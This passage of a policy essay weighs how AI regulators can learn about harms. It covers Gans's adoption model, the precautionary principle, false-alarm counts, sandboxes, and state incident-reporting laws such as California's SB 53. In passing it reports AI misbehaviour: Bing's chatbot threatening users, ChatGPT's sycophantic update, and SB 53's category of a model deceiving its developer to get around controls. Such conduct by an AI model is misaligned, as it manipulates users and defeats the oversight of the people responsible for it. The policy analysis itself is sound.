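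Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this way of learning "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. In Gans's model there are two periods, and a regulator who allows no AI in the first learns nothing by the second. The chance of detecting a real harm equals the rate of adoption, so half adoption gives a half chance. If society can reverse the adoption, the regulator should allow it in full at once whenever the probability of harm is below:

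(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The benefit in each period is b, the damage is d, and δ is the weight the regulator gives to the second period. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) With a benefit of 100, damage of 300 and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 50%, compared with 33% without any learning. The regulator should accept an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn for the second.

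Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator inclined to approve should be more cautious, while one inclined to refuse may still want limited adoption to learn from it.

### The same product under four sets of conditions

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI product would bring benefits of $100 million a year for two years, but has a 40% chance of also doing $300 million of damage a year. The expected result of a year's use is a loss of $20 million (100 − 0.4 × 300), so a regulator that could never learn more should refuse it.

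Now suppose the regulator will know by the end of the first year whether the product is harmful, either from people's use of it or from laboratory research.

| Where the knowledge comes from | Can the regulator withdraw the product? | Allow now | Wait a year, then decide | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | +$40 million | 0 | Allow now |
| Use | No | −$40 million | 0 | Refuse |
| Laboratory | Yes | +$40 million | +$60 million | Wait |
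| Laboratory | No | −$40 million | +$60 million | Wait |

In the top row, the first year brings an average loss of $20 million. There is a 60% chance that the product is safe and earns $100 million in the second year, which adds $60 million to the average. If the product is harmful, the regulator withdraws it after the first year. If the regulator cannot withdraw a harmful product, the average loss is $20 million in each year. If laboratory tests can show whether the product is safe, waiting for them earns the same $60 million on average without the first year's loss.

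The answer also depends on the probability. If it is 25% instead of 40%, the regulator should allow the product now in every row except the last.

The value of a trial depends on how likely it is to reveal the harm. If a trial with 10% of the intended users were certain to reveal it, the trial would be worth $58 million in the top row, more than a full launch. It would be worth $50 million even if it could not be withdrawn. But if the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, as Gans assumes, a trial that could not be withdrawn would lose $4 million on average.

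Gans's case for speed therefore assumes that more use always brings more knowledge. For many harms, further use stops adding much knowledge fairly early. By the 3/n rule, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will usually show up among the first 30,000, if somebody recognises it. Extending the product to 500 million people after that mostly increases the number of people harmed. Other harms appear only at scale, such as the flood of AI-written stories that led magazines to close their submission pages. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first but changes behaviour once it is widespread. These harms are the best argument for learning from use, but widespread habits are among the hardest things to reverse.

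The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might teach something and that society could try a technology in a few sectors first. Whether a danger becomes apparent before deployment or through use varies from case to case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. But six years before the first MCAS crash, Boeing's simulator had shown how dangerous the system could be.

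Both models also describe risk rather than ignorance, since the regulator knows how large the damage would be and how likely it is. Under ignorance, the 40% in the example would be a guess. In Gans's model, the regulator sees any sign of harm that emerges during use, whereas in practice the company usually sees it first.

### Trial and error against precaution

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning from use in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people cannot know all the effects of a new thing before they try it, so a rule against any trial that might do harm would also stop them from discovering what is safe. Such a rule can also cause harm that goes unnoticed, because a banned product might have prevented more harm than it caused. Wildavsky accepted that governments should prevent dangers that they can predict well and know how to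 address. For other dangers he preferred resilience, by which he meant keeping enough wealth, knowledge and flexibility to recover from surprises.

Trial and error works only if the errors are small enough to survive and people notice them in time to stop. Women took DES in the 1950s, and the harm to their daughters was not recognised until 1971. The people who run a trial are also often not the ones who suffer from its errors. A company that gains from a launch and bears little of the damage will experiment too much, and Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion about firms in their model.

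In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulators to forbid anything that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Delaying a new medicine, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

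This objection is decisive against the strong form, but few regulators follow that form. The weaker form is only that a lack of proof is not a sufficient reason to do nothing, so regulators can still compare the dangers of acting and of not acting. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. That may explain why some people oppose precaution, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection.

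Regulators can take precautions without banning a product. Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), describe how the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites in use but lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines and still protected against botulism.

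### Counting false alarms

Precaution is wasteful if regulators often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. The editors of the EEA's first volume asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they thought suitable.

Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume updates a study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, including a 1995 book by Wildavsky. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

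Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms: an expected return of a maize disease, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, the regulator had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the action had created a new danger.

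Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praises the idea of such a count but objects to how the researchers sorted the cases. Cox argues that they treated some risks as real based on deliberately cautious official assumptions or statistical associations that nobody had shown to be causal. By these criteria, even a non-existent risk could count as real.

Hansen and Tickner drew their cases from published complaints, so four in 88 is the share of those complaints that proved correct. To measure how often precaution is unnecessary, researchers would have to start with a list of precautionary rules and follow each one, including those nobody complained about. The threshold for calling a case a false alarm also favours a low count, because evidence of no harm is hard to obtain. If, for illustration, regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and half proved harmless, the count would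 rise from four to about 19, more than a fifth of the total. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than their data allow. Their more modest finding, that many famous "false alarms" were not false, seems sound, though Cox's criticism applies to some of the cases.

Acting on a false alarm can also be a good decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, then, ignoring side effects, it was worth the money at any chance of a pandemic above 7%. An official who acts whenever the chance is 10% will be right to do so, yet nothing will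 happen nine times out of ten. So a very low rate of false alarms could mean that regulators act too rarely.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The official in charge thought distribution would then take too long, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. The pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the programme because of 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths. By then, some 40 million people had received the vaccine. Storage would have avoided this irreversible step while still letting officials release the vaccine later. Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was clearly wrong even in hindsight, but they criticise officials for not discussing the alternative openly.

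The EEA's editors tried to allow for hindsight in the first volume too, by asking contributors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. *Late lessons from early warnings: towards precaution and realism in research and policy* (Gee and Krayer von Krauss, 2005) attributes the much larger number of examples of missed harms than of false alarms to a bias in the methods of health and environmental science and to the weight of short-term economic and political interests. Both explanations are plausible, but the way the EEA's editors chose their cases would have produced much the same imbalance.

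### Evidence-based AI policy

In AI, the dispute is mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took the milder position that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

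*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published an account of the causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. Some effects are much easier to measure than others, and many researchers depend on the industry for money or jobs. A government that waits for evidence of a harm before acting may therefore wait a long time.

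Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to register models, assess risks, monitor use and report incidents, and weak evidence is a reason to adopt these sooner. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, none of which requires a legislator to name a harm first. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States one each.

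This distinction removes much of the disagreement with Bommasani's group, which also favoured incident reporting and monitoring but did not say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the group's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. That complaint is fair, but it does not affect whether the group's argument is right. The laws on chatbots and suicide give the argument some support, because several American states have required detection methods that nobody has shown to work.

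Casado's test, which compares AI with older technology, is harder to reconcile with the fact that some harms are unknown before deployment. The comparison is sensible for a named danger, such as instructions for making a poison that anyone can already find in a library. But nobody can estimate the marginal risk of a harm that nobody has listed, so under this test such a harm would never justify a rule. The test can also exclude known harms, just as a similar condition in OpenAI's framework for severe risks excludes emotional reliance.

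Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burdens of process rules. They describe the downside of registration as some extra paperwork, but monitoring users' conversations reduces their privacy, and paperwork is a bigger burden for a small company. The reports also have to reach someone with time to read them, which was a problem even for the FDA.

### Rare disasters and resilience

Waiting for evidence works worst for rare, very large harms. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023) that AI policy focuses on immediate problems, such as biased lending software, and neglects unlikely events that could damage a whole society. Companies have little reason to guard against such events, because others would suffer most of the harm.

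We learn little about rare disasters from experience. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 90% chance of not happening in a decade, and ten years without one would look like proof of safety. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Acemoglu and Lensman are right that no news is good news, but the absence of a rare disaster is only weak evidence of safety.

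Kolt's argument has its own weakness, because anybody can imagine a catastrophe and a regulator can't prepare separately for each one. Preparations that help against many at once are therefore worth more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what anyone can achieve by restricting them or training them to behave well. They accept that slowing AI down can gain valuable time, but they object to delay that merely protects existing arrangements, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

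Resilience makes the choice between speed and delay matter less. In the example above, preparations that cut the damage from $300 million to $240 million would turn the expected loss into a gain of $4 million a year, so the regulator could allow the product without learning anything. Gans similarly finds that a government that can limit the damage gains less from rushing to learn about it. Some preparations are general, such as secure computers, spare hospital capacity and backups, but these can miss a particular harm. Secure computers would not help a person whose chatbot has convinced them they are in danger.

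### Reversibility, spread, delay and monitoring

The choice depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the decision to deploy. Reversal can mean withdrawing the product or undoing the harm it has caused, and the models tend to merge the two. Withdrawal stops new harm, but old harm may remain. Chemie Grünenthal could take thalidomide off sale at once, but that did nothing for the children it had already harmed. In AI, a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace it within a day, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman add that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

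Speed of spread matters mainly in relation to the delay before a harm shows. If a product starts with N users, doubles its users every D months and causes a harm that takes T months to recognise, the number of users by then is:

N × 2^(T/D)

Suppose a product starts with a million users and the harm takes a year to recognise. If use doubles every year, two million people will be using it by then. If use doubles every two months, 64 million will. With the same rapid growth but a harm recognised within a month, only 1.4 million will be using it. A fast launch is therefore much easier to defend for a product whose faults appear at once than for a chatbot, because emotional dependence takes longer to develop.

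Regulators can learn from deployment only if someone is monitoring for harm. In the top row of the table, allowing the product was worth $40 million because the regulator was certain to discover any harm within the first year. If the chance of discovery is below 50%, the expected cost of leaving a harmful product in use for the second year is more than $40 million, and the regulator should refuse the product.

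Monitoring a deployment also requires measuring the right thing. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update on a small group of users before its full release, which could have revealed the sycophancy while few people were exposed to it. But one of the test's main measures was whether users liked the replies, and they did, so that measure did not reveal the problem.

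## What a regulator that learns would do

Monitoring a product is useful only if the regulator changes something when it finds a problem. The argument for a learning culture is that institutional ignorance is a failure of communication and attention, so a regulator can reduce it without new science, although nobody can abolish societal ignorance.

Information is easily lost on the way to a decision. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people, each of whom has an 80% chance of passing it on. It reaches the decision-maker only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A second, independent route with the same odds would raise that to 65%, but it would add little if one manager could block both routes. (The 80% is invented.)

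Institutional learning has improved slowly. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which closes the second volume of *Late lessons*, reports that since 2001 policymakers had become better at drawing on more diverse sources of information but had made less progress in removing institutional obstacles to learning. Government departments and scientific fields still worked in separate "silos".

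### Single-loop and double-loop learning

A distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978), by the American organisational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, helps to explain why. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error but keeps the assumptions behind its work. In double-loop learning, it revises the assumptions too. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold is an example of single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the thermostat was set to the right temperature.

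Governments' response to sulphur pollution involved both kinds of learning. In the 1950s, sulphurous smoke caused serious outbreaks of respiratory illness in European cities, and governments responded with taller chimneys and smokeless fuel. This was single-loop learning, because they still assumed sulphur was a local danger that dilution would remove. City air improved, but the gases drifted to Scandinavia and fell as acid rain. Norway accepted the evidence in 1976 and Britain in 1985. Double-loop learning came when governments began to consider where the sulphur ended up. In a 1994 treaty, they based national limits partly on how much acid distant soils and lakes could absorb. The European Environment Agency suggests that the success of the tall chimneys may have distracted attention from the wider problem.

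Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, describes a similar pattern in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She says that after a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas in 1984 and killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk. But nobody developed new methods for assessing what happens when a company moves a dangerous process to a country with very different industrial practices.

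Jasanoff calls risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" because they look complete while leaving out whatever does not fit them. She proposes "technologies of humility", which are habits of thought for dealing with what is unknown or uncontrollable. A regulator using them would ask how officials frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how the benefits and harms are distributed, and how people learn from experience. Asking who is vulnerable might have led OpenAI to think about lonely or deluded users before it changed ChatGPT's personality. However, a regulator could answer all four questions and still not know what to decide.

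### Practices for finding missing knowledge

A regulator that learns would first look for blind spots in whichever discipline dominates a decision. Doctors concerned with immediate illness shaped the early safety standards for asbestos and radiation, and the European Environment Agency reports that long-term effects got much less attention. In the late 1960s a British committee on antibiotics in farming, chaired by Michael Swann, recommended a single body to advise on their use in people, animals and food. Britain did not adopt the idea for many years, and researchers did not follow up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. A simpler precaution would be to identify, before each approval, which relevant specialists have not seen the product, and to show it to one of them.

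Workers and users can supply solutions as well as warnings. Swedish farmers knew how to keep livestock healthy without routine antibiotics, and some gave up the drugs before the law required it. But inviting people to a meeting is not enough, because, as Jasanoff points out, a consultation held in the language of risk assessment may exclude the objections that would be new to the experts. Jasanoff also points out that disclosure can make a dispute worse instead of settling it.

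Regulators also need information that the companies they regulate do not control. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were wary of insuring against asbestos disease, decades before governments did much about it. Insurers, hospitals, schools and courts may hold similar evidence about AI.

Specialists who disagree with their organisation need protection. In the 1930s, a Californian agency dismissed scientists who criticised sardine fishing, and the fishery later collapsed. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records their complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

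Near-miss reports, which aviation has collected for fifty years, can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but more reports don't necessarily mean more danger. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the management scholar Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and expected the better-led nursing teams to have fewer medication errors. They had more recorded errors, apparently because nurses felt safer reporting them. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that regulators should expect a good reporting scheme to produce more reports at first.

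A regulator needs to revise its list of harms regularly, even after a danger becomes known. Doctors linked asbestos to lung scarring early in the twentieth century, to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another cancer, in 1960. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All could change, but none specified what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. A regulator could keep that flexibility and still commit to reviewing its list on a fixed date, or whenever it receives several similar reports that fit no category on it.

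None of this works unless the regulator's staff know enough to question a developer's engineers, recognise an evasive answer and decide what to ask next. They don't need to be able to repeat the engineers' work.

### Sandboxes and what they teach

British policymakers have tried to build learning into regulation. In 2019 the innovation agency Nesta promoted "anticipatory regulation", in which regulators watch for new technologies, test rules on a small scale and adjust them. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) divides the approach into foresight, experiments and learning. In one Canadian experiment, the transport ministry let flight schools train pilots in light sport aircraft, which the rules normally prohibited. The ministry then used data on reliability, noise and emissions to decide whether to change the rules.

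The best-known kind of experiment is the regulatory sandbox, where companies test a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with real customers and some relief from normal rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016. In a review the next year, the FCA reported that it had accepted 50 of the 146 applications to the first two rounds. About 90% of the firms that tested products in the first round went on towards a wider launch. This figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had chosen the firms and the review had no comparison group.

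*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, made a better comparison, between firms that entered the British sandbox and firms that did not. Entry raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to file patents. These are good results for a policy meant to encourage new companies, but the study did not measure whether the FCA discovered harms earlier or wrote better rules.

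A sandbox with few customers, like a small drug trial, will probably miss rare harms. Sandboxes are better for finding out how a product works in practice and where existing rules do not fit it.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide access to an AI sandbox. A company that follows the authority's guidance in the sandbox in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. Ahern thinks it is too early to evaluate anticipatory regulation as a whole, partly because good foresight may lead officials to do nothing for now. Evidence on other reforms meant to help regulators learn is also thin, and even the study of America's 2007 drug-safety law could not isolate the law's effect.

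### Reporting and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

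- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, and arise in one of a few listed ways;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

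OpenAI's sycophantic update would not have counted as a reportable incident, and neither would a single suicide linked to a chatbot. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the developer would have had to report it only if it met the test for deception, and whether it did is debatable. The EU's definition of a serious incident also has gaps, but it does include a single death.

The law's most promising feature is that it also lets members of the public file reports. But the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack requires a report to give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". A parent or nurse who noticed a new kind of harm would have to argue that it fit an existing category.

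Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. This could bring dangers like those of the 2026 tests to officials' attention before a model goes on sale. Late amendments weakened the bill in other ways. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from whistleblower protection. The staff of the outside firm that built Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, would probably not be protected.

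Even employees have special protection mainly when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. An employee who reported concerns about users' emotional dependence would have to rely on more general laws. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies covered. Advocates of learning want scheduled revisions of this kind, but this one does not cover the definition of an incident.

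New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state has already opened a register for them. A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner but does not widen the range of harms they hear about.

Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them too, but not until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says those auditors would have assessed whether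 developers complied with their own safety protocols.

That kind of audit is useful for single-loop learning. In April 2025, such an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had run all its planned tests on the ChatGPT update and still not noticed that none of them measured sycophancy. Illinois could get more from its audits by asking auditors to name the most important danger the developer's protocol leaves out.

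### A form for a harm with no category

A reporting form can make a new harm easier to recognise if people describe what happened before they choose a category. The design below combines lessons from the earlier cases.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| What happened, in your own words? | Records details that a fixed list might exclude |
| What did you expect to happen instead? | Reveals an assumption that may be wrong |
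| Who was affected, and were they using the AI system? | Finds harm to bystanders |
| Did harm occur, nearly occur, or do you only suspect it? | Accepts near misses and vague concerns |
| Was the model on public release, in internal use or in a test? | Covers harm before release |
| Whom have you already told, and how did they respond? | Shows where a warning got stuck |
| Which category fits best? "None" and "not sure" are acceptable answers. | Keeps unclassified reports together |

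In April 2025, an OpenAI tester could have written that the new model felt slightly off and chosen "only suspect" and "none". A magazine editor could have reported a flood of AI-written stories without having to show that anyone had broken a rule or that a model had malfunctioned.

How staff handle the completed form matters more than its wording. They should keep the original account, because a later reader may see a pattern that the first one missed. A person should read every report marked "none" or "not sure". To use invented figures, if a regulator received 10,000 reports a year and 5% were unclassified, spending 20 minutes on each of those 500 would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one employee's time. The regulator could require staff to decide in writing whether to add a category once three unconnected people have sent similar reports, the same minimum that analysts of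 drug reports often use.

Some unclassified reports will be mistaken or malicious, and companies could file trivial ones to hide a serious one. The rule of three would stop a single odd report from changing the list, but it would not remove such reports.

### Registers and private regulators

An incident form helps only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments also keep a register of the most advanced models. A developer would have to disclose a model's size, the sources of its training data, the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's risks, but the model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield would set the threshold for registration at the point where the government no longer knows enough about the models, rather than where officials think they become dangerous,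 so the register would not depend on a list of harms.

Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker may legally work. If one developer disclosed that its model had a dangerous ability, the government could suspend the registration of other models until their developers had tested for it. New York's more limited register lists developers and does not require this information about each model. Hadfield also wants a register of AI agents, so that anyone an agent harms can find out whom to sue.

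Hadfield's most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set an outcome, such as no increase in the risk that terrorists could make a biological weapon. It would license several private regulators, each with its own methods for achieving that outcome, and every developer would have to hire one. A private regulator that failed to achieve the outcome would lose its licence. Competition should draw money and experts into inventing better tests.

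Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that leniency would be bad business, because a regulator that lost its licence would have no customers. This argument holds for failures that happen often enough to count, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another's have a 3% chance. After five years, there is an 82% chance that neither group has caused one, in which case the government could not tell the two regulators apart by their results.

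The system would also depend on governments naming the right outcomes. If no government had asked for protection against emotional dependence, no private regulator would lose its licence for ignoring it. A market could therefore produce better tests for known harms while the register and the incident forms were used to look for new ones.

### Objections to learning

A regulator can use learning as an excuse for doing nothing. Ahern argues that when policymakers revise their rules, it doesn't usually mean they made a mistake, and that the main failures would be not preparing and not studying the results. By that standard, an agency could defend almost any delay as long as it kept studying. But the Swann committee wrote in 1969 that "the cry for more research" should not hold up its recommendations. The European Environment Agency advises officials to say at the start which question the research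 must answer, how long it should take, and whether protective measures will come before or after it. A regulator that learns can also still punish companies. An AI regulator could waive penalties for accidental breaches that companies report promptly, as aviation regulators do for pilots, while fining companies that conceal incidents.

Businesses reasonably complain that frequent revision makes it hard to plan. A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping the list of harms that developers must look for separate from the rules about what they may sell. Adding a harm to the list might mean one more test for each new model, so annual changes would be tolerable. Rules that could force a company to redesign or withdraw a product should change less often and with more notice. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note that the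 problem is usually too little revision, because governments rarely reopen a rule that was hard to agree on.

Companies' control of information is harder to overcome. Hadfield explains that governments can buy a car and crash it, but someone who tests a chatbot from outside cannot tell how often real users ask a given question, or whether the company has since changed the model. Compulsory disclosure helps, but Jasanoff warns that "the limits of the regulator's imagination" also limit what a company has to find out. Regulators did not ask about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals until after disasters. A register could include an open question about any serious risk that the other questions had missed. A company that knew of such a risk and left the answer blank would be making a false statement. But a company that had deliberately avoided investigating could truthfully leave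 it blank, so regulators would still need the power to order tests.

Regulators also lack staff, as the FAA did when it oversaw Boeing. Charging developers fees would help pay for more staff, and American drug companies have helped pay for reviews of their products since 1992. Fees can make an agency too anxious to please the companies that fund it, so legislators should set the fees by law rather than let companies negotiate them. Private regulators might find it easier to pay engineers well, but the government would still need its own experts to judge those regulators.

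The most serious difficulty is that better procedures do not cure motivated ignorance, like that of the British officials who left the rule on head meat alone. Officials may behave differently if they have to refuse a warning in public. When America's air accident investigators make a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. The reasons can still be bad, but outsiders can read and challenge them. California has made such scrutiny harder for AI by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more frankly, and it protects details that could help an attacker. The state could keep those details confidential but publish a short description of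 each warning and the state's reply.
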